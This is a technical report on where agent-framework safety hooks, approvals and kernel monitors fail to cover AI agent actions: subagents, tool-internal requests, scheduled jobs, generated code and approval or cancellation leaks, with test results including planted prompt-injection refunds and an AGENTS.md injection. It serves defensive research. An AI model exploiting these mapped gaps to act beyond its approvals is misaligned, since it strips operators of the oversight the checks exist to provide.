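A developer can also build an agent separately as a LangGraph graph and give the finished graph to Deep Agents as a subagent. The main agent still starts it with `task`, so a hook can block it from starting. But LangChain says such graphs are "used as provided", so they contain only the checks their developer built in.

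The thread *FileSystem middleware* on LangChain's forum shows how a team could lose checks this way by accident. A user named bassuniz wanted to remove Deep Agents' file instructions from one subagent's prompt. Another user, who had read the source code, recommended replacing the declared subagent with a precompiled one, and reported that a precompiled subagent skips the standard middleware and does not inherit permissions.

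The advice solves the prompt problem, but the developer then has to restore the file permissions and any approval checks by hand. A colleague reviewing a prompt change might not think to look for them.

### Subagents started from code

With an optional component, a Deep Agents model can write a short program that starts subagents. LangChain's *Interpreters* describes the `eval` tool, which runs the program, and the `task()` function, which the program calls to start a subagent. In an example from LangChain's *Use interpreters to dispatch and orchestrate Deep Agents subagents from code*, the program sends each support ticket in a batch to a subagent for bugs, feature requests or questions.

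A tool hook on the main agent receives the `eval` call and the program's text. It can block the whole program, but it may not be able to determine how many subagents the program will start or what instructions they will receive, because both can depend on data the program reads as it runs. LangChain lets programs start subagents by default when an agent has both subagents and the component that runs these programs. Setting `subagents` to false makes the model use the ordinary `task` tool instead, so the hook receives a separate call for each subagent.

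Developers can also let these programs call other tools. This option is off by default and works only for tools on a list the developer writes. In July 2026, LangChain warned that such calls skip the normal tool path and that it does not enforce approval settings for each call. A shop that relies on approvals should therefore keep its refund and e-mail tools off the list.

### Background and remote agents

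A background subagent works while the main agent continues its conversation. In Deep Agents, the main agent starts one by calling a tool that creates a new thread on a server. LangChain says the tool returns the thread's ID at once. A hook that wraps this tool call can refuse the launch. If it allows the launch, the hook finishes when the ID arrives, before the subagent has produced anything to inspect.

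The main agent later asks for the subagent's result or receives a notification. Deep Agents inserts the notification as a `HumanMessage`, the same type it uses for user messages. It also adds a marker to the message's metadata, and a filter should check for that marker before treating the text as a user's request.

The subagent may run in the same deployment or on a remote server that another team maintains. Either way, it has its own thread and state, and anyone who wants to hook its actions must install the hooks on the subagent itself.

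A remote subagent may also lack the information a check needs. Deep Agents automatically passes the run's context, such as the customer's identity, to ordinary subagents, but LangChain says a remote subagent receives none. To enforce its rule that order details may go only to the customer, the shop would have to supply the customer's address another way. It should not rely on the task description, because the model writes it.

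The main agent cannot approve a background subagent's request on the user's behalf. The application has to answer on the subagent's own thread, so an approval screen that lists only the main agent's requests would leave the subagent waiting. If the main agent sends the subagent new instructions before the request is answered, Deep Agents drops the request.

LangSmith, LangChain's tracing service, stores the background run as a separate trace. Deep Agents tags the subagent's thread with the main agent's thread ID, but LangChain warns that anyone with access to the thread can edit this metadata. For an audit, the shop should also write both thread IDs to its own log when the subagent launches.

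Claude Code's subagent definitions have a `background` setting. A team that uses it should attach any check on the finished work to `SubagentStop`, which fires when the subagent finishes, rather than to the hook that follows the `Agent` call. A `SubagentStop` script can make the subagent keep working, for instance to correct a report, but it cannot undo what the subagent has already done.

### Handoffs

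After a handoff, the second agent may answer the user directly. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the handoff call does not trigger tool guardrails, so the only automatic checks left are those on the agents and their function tools.

Suppose the shop uses three agents in a chain. An intake agent reads the customer's message, a refund agent decides what to pay, and a correspondence agent writes the reply. The shop gives each of them an input guardrail and an output guardrail:

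| Agent | Input guardrail | Output guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Runs | Does not run |
| Refund | Does not run | Does not run |
| Correspondence | Does not run | Runs |

The SDK ties these guardrails to the first and last agents, so neither runs on the refund agent, which spends the money. The conversation it takes over may also contain tool results that arrived after the intake agent's check.

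Testing can easily miss this. If a customer asks about opening hours and the intake agent answers alone, both of its guardrails run, so a test suite of short questions would pass. But the intake agent's output guardrail does not run if another agent ends the conversation.

The shop can put an output guardrail on every agent that might give the final answer, but those guardrails don't check the refund itself. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. A guardrail on the refund function runs no matter which agent calls it. Approvals also work after a handoff and inside an agent used as a tool.

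### Subagents on the provider's servers

OpenAI's API can also run multiple agents, a feature that is in beta. A root agent starts subagents with an action named `spawn_agent`, which the API executes itself. The application receives a record of the action, and OpenAI tells developers not to execute it or send back a result. A hook can therefore log a subagent's start but cannot block it.

The record leaves out much of the content because the API encrypts messages between agents, including the subagent's first task, and does not offer reasoning summaries while the subagent feature is on. By default, three subagents can be active at once, but there is no fixed limit on their total number or on how many levels deep they go. A developer can instruct the model not to create subagents unless the user asks, but the model may not follow the instruction. The only sure way to prevent unrequested subagents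 is to leave the feature off.

Any agent in the team can request a function tool, but the application has to execute it, so a blocking check on the function covers every agent. Each request includes the requesting agent's path, such as `/root/reviewer/tester`. A safety layer can use this path to identify the subagent and every agent above it. Most local frameworks don't link subagents to their parents this well.

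Hooks cannot monitor hosted tools, whether there is one agent or several. All the agents share one set of tools, so a developer cannot give a research subagent fewer tools than the root agent.

| Method | Can a hook refuse the start? | Which checks cover the subagent's actions? | Link to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Agents, isolated | Yes | Inherited approvals and permissions, and the subagent's own middleware | ID of the `task` call |
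| Deep Agents, forked | Yes | The same, plus inherited middleware | ID of the `task` call |
| Deep Agents, precompiled | Yes | Those built into the graph | ID of the `task` call |
| Deep Agents, background | Yes, at launch | Those installed where the subagent runs | Thread IDs |
| Claude Code | Yes, through the `Agent` tool | Hooks from settings, policy and plugins | Agent ID and prompt ID |
| Codex (May 2026) | Not at `SubagentStart` | Needs a test in the installed version | Parent's session ID |
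| Agents SDK, handoff | Not with a tool guardrail | Tool guardrails and approvals | Same run |
| OpenAI's hosted agents | No | Checks on function tools | Agent's path |

### The refund assistant's e-mail

For example, suppose the customer e-mails a complaint and asks the shop to send a copy of the order to a repair company. The shop's rule about order details forbids this.

If the shop uses Deep Agents, with the rule in custom middleware on the main agent, the following happens:

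1. The main agent calls `task` with the description "Handle the correspondence for order K-2041" (action 4).
2. The hook receives the call. It contains no refund and no recipient, so neither of the shop's rules applies and the hook allows it.
3. The subagent looks up the complaint, finds the request and calls the e-mail tool with two addresses (action 5). The subagent has not inherited the middleware, so no check runs and the repair company receives the order details.
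4. The main agent receives the sentence "I have replied to the customer."

Now suppose the shop uses Claude Code, with the same rule in a `PreToolUse` script in its settings file. The script covers every tool on the `shop` server:

1. The main agent calls the `Agent` tool. The script's matcher selects only the shop's tools, so the script does not run.
2. The subagent calls `mcp__shop__send_email` with the two addresses. Claude Code runs the script, which receives the addresses, the text and the subagent's ID.
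3. The script finds an address that does not belong to the customer and denies the call. The subagent receives the reason and can write to the customer alone.

In Deep Agents, the safety layer receives action 4 (starting the subagent) but not action 5 (the e-mail). The reverse is true in Claude Code, which is much more useful here because, of the two actions, only the e-mail changed anything outside the model.

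In Deep Agents, the shop could close the gap by adding the middleware to the subagent or by expressing the rule as an approval setting, which the subagent inherits. In Python, a developer can attach a function that pauses only certain calls, such as those with an unknown recipient. An employee would decide on each paused call, which takes longer than an automatic refusal.

### Inheriting checks or configuring them separately

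Inheriting the parent agent's checks is the safer default for subagents, for the same reason that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended fail-safe defaults. An inherited check that doesn't fit the subagent causes a refusal that somebody notices, whereas a subagent whose developer forgot to add a check works normally, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

In LangChain's Deep Agents, subagents can inherit approvals and permissions but not custom middleware. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since middleware does many jobs besides safety. For example, a component that adds a shop's greeting to every prompt would be a nuisance in a subagent that sorts error logs. The rule roughly separates controls from other behavior, but developers can also write safety rules as custom middleware, and subagents don't inherit those either.

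Delay is a weak objection to simple checks. Yuan and colleagues measured 8.3 milliseconds per call for Aegis, which would add about a third of a second to a subagent's run of 40 tool calls. A check that uses a model to judge every call would take far longer, but the shop could limit it to tools that have effects, such as payments and e-mail.

Duplicate checks mostly cause problems in records. If Claude Code runs one script from the settings file and another from the subagent's definition, a denial from either one blocks the call. But if both scripts add refunds to a daily total, the total will be too high. Checking both the delegation and the e-mail is not duplication, because the delegation call contains the purpose and the e-mail call contains the recipient.

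Some subagents need different rules. The simplest way to restrict a research subagent is to give it only search tools. An inherited script can also read the subagent's type and apply different rules to each type. In Claude Code, the type is a name from a definition file, and a project's file overrides a user's personal file with the same name. A script that gives one type more freedom should therefore rely on an administrator-managed definition, which takes precedence over both.

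How a framework combines a subagent's rules with existing ones matters more than whether it allows exceptions. Claude Code adds a subagent's hooks to the organization's, so a subagent can become stricter but not looser. In Deep Agents, a subagent's file permissions replace the main agent's. Suppose the main agent has a rule against writing to the refund policy folder, and a developer gives the subagent a single rule against writing to the drafts folder. The subagent can edit the refund policy, because Deep Agents allows any file operation that no rule matches. To prevent this, the developer has to copy the main agent's rule into the subagent's list.

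For the few tools that can do real damage, the shop can avoid most of these problems by putting the check inside each tool's function. The check then runs for the main agent, a subagent or an agent that takes over after a handoff, as long as they all use that function. In Deep Agents, the function can also read the calling agent's name from the run's metadata and log it.

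## Network calls and processes started inside a tool

A tool hook receives the tool's name and arguments before the tool runs, and the result afterward. In between, the tool's code can open network connections, start other programs and write files without the framework calling any hook.

Anthropic lists four fields that a hook receives before Claude Code runs a shell command: the command, an optional description such as "Run test suite", a time limit and a flag for running in the background. The model writes the description, so a script should check the command itself. After the command runs, the hook receives its printed output, which may be only "done" even if the command contacted ten servers.

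### Requests that a tool sends itself

Suppose a shop's order lookup tool queries a database, asks a delivery company where the parcel is and has a second language model translate the answer. The framework makes one tool call, so the tool hook runs once before it and once after, and doesn't capture the three requests made inside the tool. Hooks around model calls also miss the translation, because they cover only calls made by the framework, and the tool's own code contacts the model provider.

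An assessor can find some of these requests without new software. If a provider's bill shows more model calls than the hook's log, other code is making the extra calls. The assessor can also search each tool's source code for outside addresses. The developer can then send all such requests through one shared function and put the policy check there.

A sandbox may ask the user before a command connects to the network, but a safety layer cannot always answer that prompt for the user. Claude Code does not run its `PermissionRequest` hooks when a sandboxed command requests network access. Anthropic suggests a notification hook instead, which runs after the prompt has waited about six seconds and cannot deny the request. According to OpenAI, Codex ran its `PermissionRequest` hook for approvals of managed network access in May 2026, and the hook could deny access.

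### Shell commands and the processes they start

The command `npm test` runs whatever tests a software project defines. It may start dozens of child processes, which are programs started by another program, but the hook receives only the command `npm test`.

When a hook applies only to certain commands, Claude Code looks for them only on the command line. If the hook is for Git commands, Claude Code splits `npm test && git push` into two commands, finds the second and runs the hook. If it cannot determine which commands the line contains, it runs the hook anyway. But if the project's test script pushes to Git, the push command is in a file, so the filter does not match it and the hook does not run.

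As in Codex, a hook on file edits misses a shell command that writes the same file. Anthropic gives the example of `.env`, where developers often keep passwords, and refers them to the sandbox configuration.

Since version 2.1.269, Claude Code can also report which files a shell command changed. A `PostToolUse` hook receives a field called `bashEditDiff`, with up to 200 file paths and the changed lines of up to five files. Anthropic calls the list "best effort" and says it is for finding what to review, not for enforcing a policy. Its documentation gives several reasons why the list may be wrong or missing:

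- The list covers one Git repository and leaves out files that Git ignores. Developers usually tell Git to ignore `.env` so that they don't publish their passwords, so the list would probably miss the very file in Anthropic's example.
- Background commands produce no list, and neither do Git commands that replace the working files, such as `git checkout`.
- If another process changes files at the same time, the list may include its changes. Claude Code sets a `shared` flag when the other process is a second shell call in the same repository.
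- Unless a developer turns recording on, Claude Code records changes only in two of its permission modes, and only when it has directed the model to edit files through the shell.

A review script can at least check the flags that mark lists as skipped or incomplete, and send those commands to a person instead of treating an empty list as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Jobs that run later

An agent can also set up a job to run after the current conversation. Whether hooks cover that job depends on what starts it. Claude Code's own scheduled tasks belong to a session. When one is due, Claude Code runs the `UserPromptSubmit` hooks as if a user had typed the prompt, and a hook can block the prompt.

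If the agent adds a job to the operating system's scheduler, such as cron on Linux, the scheduler starts the job, perhaps days after the agent has exited. The hook receives the command or file edit that installs the job, but it receives nothing when the job runs. A safety layer should therefore check the creation of a scheduled job separately, as Maloyan and Namiot do with a separate hook in their design.

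### Tool calls from generated code

Some agents write a short program that calls tools, instead of proposing each call separately. For example, the program can loop over a hundred orders and return only a total, so the individual results never enter the model's context. *Give Your Agents an Interpreter* (Lovell, 2026) reports that this used up to 35% fewer tokens on some tasks in LangChain's early tests. Whether a check runs on each call inside the program depends on the vendor.

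OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a design in which the developer's own functions remain under the developer's control. In its example, the model compares stock with demand for one product:

1. The model writes a JavaScript program that requests `get_inventory` and `get_demand`. OpenAI runs the program on its servers, where it has no direct network access.
2. The program pauses. The API sends both requests to the developer's application, each with a `caller` field that identifies the program.
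3. The application runs the functions and returns 42 units in stock and 31 units requested.
4. The program resumes, calculates a shortage of zero and gives the model a short summary.

The application can refuse either request before it runs the function. If a framework handles these requests in its ordinary tool path, its hook should run for each one, but a team would need to test this. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every such call, and to require approval for high-impact actions regardless of the caller. It also recommends keeping writes out of these programs. By default, the programs can't call write tools, because a developer must first allow them to call a tool in its `allowed_callers` setting.

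Programs can also use hosted tools, including OpenAI's code interpreter, and the application does not execute those calls. For MCP tools, an approval setting can still pause the program.

Anthropic's version works similarly. When generated code calls one of the developer's tools, the response stops with a tool request, and the `caller` field identifies the code run that made the call. According to Anthropic, the developer's program then supplies the result, so the program can check the call first.

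In LangChain's Deep Agents, generated code runs inside the agent's own process. As of December 2026, tool calls from that code still skipped the normal path. LangChain mentions only approvals as affected, but a `wrap_tool_call` hook is also part of the normal path, so it probably does not run either.

A newer option called `fs` also lets generated code read, write and delete files directly through the backend, without the file tools, so neither file permissions nor approvals apply. Depending on the backend, these may be files on the host computer. LangChain recommends leaving the option off for agents that rely on permissions or approvals, or giving the code a backend that contains only files it may change.

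### Recording events in the Linux kernel

Programs on a Linux computer depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start processes and connect to networks. A monitor in the kernel can record these actions no matter which tool or script caused them.

eBPF is a Linux feature that makes such monitors practical. An administrator loads a small program into the running kernel and attaches it to an event, such as the start of a process. Before accepting the program, the kernel checks, among other things, that it will finish and that it uses only valid memory. The agent, the framework and the kernel's own code stay as they are.

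eBPF programs can also attach to functions in ordinary software. AgentSight, the monitor introduced earlier, attaches to the functions in libraries such as OpenSSL that encrypt and decrypt web traffic. It copies the agent's prompts before encryption and the model's responses after decryption. The difficult part is to connect a kernel event with the model call behind it, because the event itself contains no reference to any model.

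#### AgentSight

Zheng and colleagues have AgentSight combine three clues:

- Descent: the event comes from the agent's process or from a process that it started, directly or through others.
- Timing: the event follows a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching text: a file name, address or command in the response also appears in the event's arguments.

A second language model then reads the combined log, as in the prompt injection test described earlier. Zheng and colleagues also monitored a research agent that kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In another case, six coding agents worked on one project, and a log of 3,153 events showed that some agents were waiting for each other's file locks.

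These three cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues report no rate of false alarms or missed attacks. They measured the slowdown on three Claude Code tasks, each run three times with and without the monitor. AgentSight added 0.4% to the time for compiling a project, 3.4% for reading a code repository and 4.9% for writing code.

#### Agent-Warden

AgentSight's clues work poorly when an agent writes a file and an unrelated program reads it later. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow the file instead. Their monitor puts a mark on the agent's process and spreads it by four rules:

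1. If a marked process starts another process, the new one gets the mark.
2. If a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark and keeps it after a change of name.
3. If a process reads a marked file, the process gets the mark.
4. If a marked child process ends, its parent gets the mark.

Cui and colleagues express the rules as one equation. The vector $\tau$ has an entry for every process and file, which is 1 if it has the mark and 0 if not. For an event at time $t$ that spreads marks, the matrix $C^{(t)}$ has a single 1, which links the source of the influence to its destination:

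$$\tau^{(t+1)} = \tau^{(t)} \lor \left(\tau^{(t)} \otimes C^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", and $\otimes$ is matrix multiplication with true and false values. The destination gets the mark if the source has it, and no event in the equation removes a mark.

In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a temporary file, another command renamed it, and a separate program that the agent had not started then read it. Langfuse, a service that records events reported by applications, recorded the agent's own steps but not the later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs with each of two ways of storing the marks, on each of two types of processor.

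Cui and colleagues designed this scenario and knew which chain to expect, so the 120 successes show that the rules run reliably but don't measure how much of an agent's normal activity they would capture. The monitor added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time of an artificial workload that repeated a cycle of process and file operations 1,000 times.

Agent-Warden does not follow network connections, and it misses some faster ways of reading and writing files. It keeps marks in memory, so they disappear when the computer restarts. The fourth rule marks too much, because a parent process may never use what its child produced. A mark indicates that the agent may have had some influence, but it does not identify the model call responsible.

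#### AgentLoupe

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, replace the single mark with a numbered label that identifies a chain of activity and the model interaction that began it. Their first test involves a planted request that makes an agent schedule a harmful job:

1. AgentLoupe captures the prompt as the agent sends it and gives the sending thread a label.
2. The agent writes a script and a schedule entry, and both files receive the label.
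3. Later, the system's scheduler opens the files and runs the script. The scheduler is not a descendant of the agent, but it picks up the label from the files.
4. The script opens a network connection, and AgentLoupe attaches the same label to it.

AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries in this test and traced the connection back to the model interaction that produced the script. In the second test, one session added a harmful instruction to an `AGENTS.md` file, and a later session loaded the file and followed the instruction. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. This fills a gap in Claude Code's hooks, whose event for loaded instructions does not fire when Claude Code reads `AGENTS.md` directly.

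Labels that spread through files could soon connect everything on a computer. To limit this, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new label and records a link to the old one. An investigator can follow the link, but one bad file does not merge all later sessions into a single chain.

Bao and colleagues measured AgentLoupe and AgentSight on the same machine, with five runs of each task. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time for reading a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling. AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. On the last two tasks, most of AgentLoupe's extra time came from spreading the labels.

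They argue that AgentSight would miss the connection in both attacks because the later process is not the agent's descendant and the delay is longer than the time window. Their argument follows from AgentSight's design, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. They also have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

| | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
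| Records | Model traffic, processes, files and connections | Processes and ordinary files | Model traffic, processes, files and connections |
| Link to the agent | Descent, timing and matching text | A mark on processes and files | A numbered label on processes, files and connections |
| Identifies the model call | By inference | No | Yes, through the label |
| Follows a file to an unrelated process | Not part of the published design | Yes | Yes |
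| Added running time, on different tasks | 0.4% to 4.9% | 0.2% to 3.5% | 4.5% to 8.0% |

All three monitors record events but do not block them. Cui and colleagues mention blocking as future work. Enforcement in the kernel or the network requires a different design.

### What system events leave out

A kernel event contains a process number, a file name or a network address, but not the reason for the action. Bao and colleagues point out that whether adding a job to the system's schedule is harmful depends on what the user asked for.

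A hook's record can supply some of that context, so it makes sense to join the two records. This may be harder for a customer service agent than for the coding agents in these studies. A coding agent usually runs as its own process and starts shell commands as child processes. A shop's assistant may serve twenty customers from one process that runs both the framework and the function tools. All of its connections would then have the same process number, and several model responses could fall within the same half second. AgentLoupe's labels are attached to a thread and an encrypted connection, which helps if each customer has a separate thread, but many servers share threads between customers. The published tests do not cover this case. A developer can make the records easier to join by having each function log the tool call's ID with every outside request.

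A monitor attached to OpenSSL's encryption functions would not capture text from a tool written in a language with its own encryption code, such as Go. The kernel would still record the connection, but not the text, until someone attached the monitor to that language's encryption functions. Before relying on such a monitor, a company should check that each tool's traffic appears in the log in readable form.

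Neither these monitors nor a local sandbox can reach work done on remote servers. For example, Anthropic's code execution tool runs commands on Anthropic's servers, so the kernel on the developer's computer records only the connection to Anthropic.

AgentSight and AgentLoupe also copy whole prompts, which may include sensitive data such as customers' addresses, and send them to another model for analysis. If a third company hosts that model, that company receives the order details the shop meant to protect. The shop could avoid this by running the analysis on its own computers.

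### The refund assistant's fraud check

The refund tool's code sends the text of the order to a second model provider, which rates the risk of fraud (action 7). Suppose the kettle cost 80 dollars:

1. The model proposes a refund of 80 dollars for order K-2041. The hook receives the order number and the amount, finds nothing against the rules and allows the call.
2. The function loads the order, with the customer's name and address, and sends it to the second provider.
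3. The provider returns a low risk rating, and the function pays the customer.
4. The hook receives the result, "Refunded 80 dollars".

The shop's rule allows order details to go only to the customer, so every refund breaks it. Requiring an employee's approval does not help, because an employee reviewing a 140-dollar refund would see the same order number and amount and would unknowingly approve the disclosure.

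AgentSight or AgentLoupe could record the connection to the fraud service and, if the function uses a supported encryption library, the text of the order. Agent-Warden does not follow network connections, so it would miss this one. In each case, the text would already have left the shop. A monitor that records connections would be more useful before launch. The shop could run a few test refunds and compare the recorded addresses with the list of services it expects, and the fraud service would appear on the first run.

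It is safer to leave the fraud check in the refund code, and have that code apply the shop's policy just before sending the request, than to turn the check into a separate function tool. A separate tool would let a hook receive the text before it leaves, but the model might not call the tool, or might alter the text. The refund code could also send less data, since a fraud rating may need only the refund amount, the age of the account and the number of earlier refunds, without the customer's name or address. If the provider needs more, the shop should write an explicit exception into its rule.

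## Hooks that run without holding the action back

A safety layer can receive every action an agent takes and still stop none of them. A hook can block an action only if the action waits for the hook's result. An action may start while the hook is still running, finish before the hook begins, or go ahead because the hook crashed. A list of a framework's hooks doesn't show whether actions wait for them or what happens when a hook crashes, so an assessor also has to find out both.

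Approval steps, cancel buttons and time limits depend on timing in the same way. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls hold actions back in six open-source agent frameworks.

### What people expect a stop to do

Khan wrote the usual expectation down as four rules:

1. While a run is waiting for a person's approval, none of the effects that the approval should control happens.
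2. An effect that the person rejects never happens.
3. Each effect happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
4. Once the caller learns that a run has stopped, through cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of that run happens.

An effect counts as having happened at its commit point, after which the tool cannot take it back. An e-mail reaches this point when the tool hands it over for delivery. A tool may therefore keep computing after a cancellation without breaking the fourth rule, as long as it changes nothing outside itself.

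Khan infers these four rules from feature names, vendors' documentation and practitioners' advice to each other, and no vendor promises them as a specification. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests the whole run rather than one branch, and its standard examples pause before tool calls and e-mails. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide which are bugs. A developer who knows a framework's scheduler well might expect less than the rules describe, but an employee who clicks "reject" probably expects all of it.

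### An e-mail that leaves while the refund waits

Suppose the shop uses OpenAI's Agents SDK and its main agent writes to customers itself. The refund tool needs an employee's approval, but the e-mail tool does not. In one response, the model proposes two tool calls, one to refund the 140-dollar kettle and one to e-mail the customer that the money is on its way.

| Time | Refund | E-mail |
|---|---|---|
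| 16:58:00 | The model proposes it | The model proposes it |
| 16:58:01 | The SDK records it as waiting for approval | The SDK runs the tool, and the e-mail leaves |
| 16:58:02 | The application puts it in an employee's queue | The customer reads that a refund is coming |
| 09:10 the next day | The employee rejects it | It is too late to stop |

The approval held the refund, but the run did not stop. Khan calls this a sibling leak, where siblings are actions in the same step of a run. The leak arises differently in each framework. LangGraph runs independent branches of a workflow at the same time, and pausing one branch does not stop another in the same step. Microsoft Agent Framework can send a message to several components at once, and LlamaIndex Workflows, which is built around events, can use them to start several steps. In the Agents SDK, the parallel actions are tool calls from a single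 model response.

A faster employee would not help, because in every failing test the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a decision. Khan repeated the LangGraph test with pauses of zero to two seconds, and the action ran during the pause in all 20 attempts at each length. In another test, the parallel branch sent a real web request, which reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the rejection. That gap only reflects the delay the test script happened to use.

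### Results for six frameworks

The main tests used no language model. Khan built the smallest workflow that could show each failure, with plain functions in place of an agent's decisions, so the results depend only on the framework. Each tool wrote one line to a log at its commit point, and Khan defined what would count as a failure before running each test. The tests show that a failure can occur, but not how often.

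The parallel action ran during the pause in all five frameworks that require approval before execution. Two of the five, LangGraph and its JavaScript version, share a design, so the result covers four independent designs. The sixth framework, CrewAI, has a human-input feature that collects feedback after the tool has run, so there is no pause to test. A company that mistook this feature for an approval step would be reviewing actions that had already happened.

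A dash in the table means the test did not apply or Khan did not run it. An asynchronous tool is one that regularly hands control back to the program while it waits.

| Framework and version | Parallel action during an approval pause | Earlier action after resuming | Blocking tool after cancellation | Asynchronous tool after cancellation | Tool after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Runs | Runs again | Finishes | Stops | Finishes |
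| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Runs | Does not repeat | Finishes | – | Stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | Runs | Does not repeat | Finishes | Stops | Finishes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Runs | Does not repeat | Finishes | Stops | Asynchronous tools stop; the SDK rejects timeouts on other tools |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval before execution | – | Finishes | – | Finishes before the caller receives the timeout |
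| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Runs | Runs again | – | Finishes | Finishes |

Every result held in at least three computing environments. But LangGraph was the only framework Khan tested in two releases, and any of the six may have changed since July 2026. Khan could not test the closed agent services that cloud companies host, because they cannot be run locally.

Small hand-built examples might exaggerate the problem, so Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. Each had three to eight nodes, with one approval pause and between one and three effects at random places. The outcome depended entirely on where an effect stood in relation to the pause:

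- In the same step as the pause but on another branch, 577 of 577 effects ran before the decision.
- On another branch in a later step, 0 of 331 did.
- Behind the approval on the same path, 0 of 363 did.

For developers, this is the paper's most useful result because it gives a rule for arranging a LangGraph workflow. An action that needs approval should come after the pause on the same path, where the workflow can skip it after a rejection. An action in a later step on another branch also waits for the decision, but the developer still has to make it depend on the answer.

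In the Agents SDK, the shop could mark the e-mail tool for approval as well, but an employee would then have to approve every routine reply. A simpler option would be to have the refund function send the confirmation itself once the payment has gone through, so that the e-mail cannot go out before the refund, whatever tool calls the model makes.

### How often models propose parallel actions

This problem rarely affects an agent whose model proposes one action at a time. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often a model proposed a consequential call together with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it made the consequential call, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rate varied widely by task, reaching 75% for GPT-4o and 90% for Llama 3.3 70B on one clean-up job. DeepSeek's V4-flash never proposed the two together on any task.

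Next, Khan connected live models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times on the three tasks that had produced most of these batches. The action happened during the approval pause in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model, a total of 215 out of 1,200. The action ran every time a model proposed the calls together.

Proposing and leaking matched perfectly largely because of how the test works. The LangGraph workflow puts the pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other, so any run that starts both branches will leak. If the approval had been attached to the consequential tool itself, as in the Agents SDK, the same pair of proposals should have left only the lookup running. The 215 runs show that the failure occurs with live models, but they are a poor estimate of how often it would occur in a well-arranged agent.

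Ordinary work produced far fewer cases. τ-bench is a public benchmark in which agents serve retail and airline customers. Over 431 turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Khan found 71 batches with a consequential call, and none also contained a harmless lookup. Claude never proposed two changes at once, but GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52 batches.

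That last number matters more to the shop than the lookups do, because the shop's risk comes from two actions that both have effects. On five tasks that needed two such actions, for instance deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o proposed both in a single response in all 500 runs. These tasks may not be unusual. Khan found that 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks have reference solutions with at least two consequential changes. A refund with a confirmation e-mail is the same kind of task. Companies would now choose newer models than those in the study, and these may batch actions more or less often, so a team should count the batches in its own traces.

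An attacker can also create the right conditions. In another test, a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o proposed the refund along with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 of these runs, the refund happened during the pause. The workflow again had the pause on a separate branch.

User reports give only partial support. Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 direct reports of stops failing. Six concern repeated actions, two concern cancellation, and five concern parallel approvals. None of those five describes an action that took effect while someone was still deciding, though an employee might never notice such an action, or might blame the tool. So far, the evidence for the approval failure comes from tests.

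A framework can avoid the problem by running one tool call at a time. The agent that comes with τ-bench does this by keeping only the first tool call in each response and dropping the rest. The drawback is that an agent that has to look up five orders then needs five model calls.

### Actions that happen twice

An employee may not answer until the next morning, so a framework saves the run and continues it later. LangGraph resumes by restarting the paused node from the beginning, so anything the node did before the pause happens again.

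Suppose one node in the shop's workflow issues a voucher for return postage and then pauses to ask an employee to approve the refund. The customer receives one voucher in the evening and another in the morning. If the node sends the order to the fraud service before it pauses, the service receives the customer's address twice.

LangGraph's documentation describes this behavior, and Khan observed it in both language versions and in all 1,000 random workflows. The problem is avoidable, since LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and the Agents SDK keep a record of completed work and do not repeat it. A LangGraph developer can ask for approval before acting, or move the earlier action into its own node. For payments, it also helps to send an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment company recognise and ignore a repeated request.

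A crash can also cause an action to be repeated. Under one setting, LangGraph writes the record of a finished task and the run's next saved state to storage in no fixed order. Khan reported to the maintainers that after a crash at this point, one machine repeated a finished node's action and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate action, and three proposed fixes were under discussion. A team that tested recovery on only one machine could easily miss the problem.

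Durable execution engines, which are built to survive crashes, are good at avoiding repeated actions. Khan ran the same tests on one of them, Temporal. It stores the result of each completed action and returns that result when it replays a run, so an action placed before the approval step ran only once. But an action on a parallel branch still ran while the approval was pending. Temporal's documentation contains no claim that a pending approval blocks other branches, and a company that adopted it for reliable approvals would still have to arrange its workflow carefully to prevent this.

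### Actions that land after a cancellation or timeout

Suppose an employee notices that the assistant is about to refund the wrong order, so they press "cancel". The application reports that the run has stopped, but the refund goes through two seconds later.

This can happen because many tools are ordinary blocking functions, which a Python framework usually runs on a separate worker thread. Cancelling the run makes the framework stop waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running. Khan found this in all five Python frameworks. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, even an asynchronous tool still ran to completion after cancellation, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt one from outside.

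Whether the button works therefore depends on how a developer wrote the tool, which the employee pressing it cannot know. Making the refund function asynchronous would help in the three frameworks that passed. On Temporal, a blocking tool stopped if it regularly signalled that it was still running, because that signal is also how the tool receives a cancellation. Without those signals, the tool completed its action.

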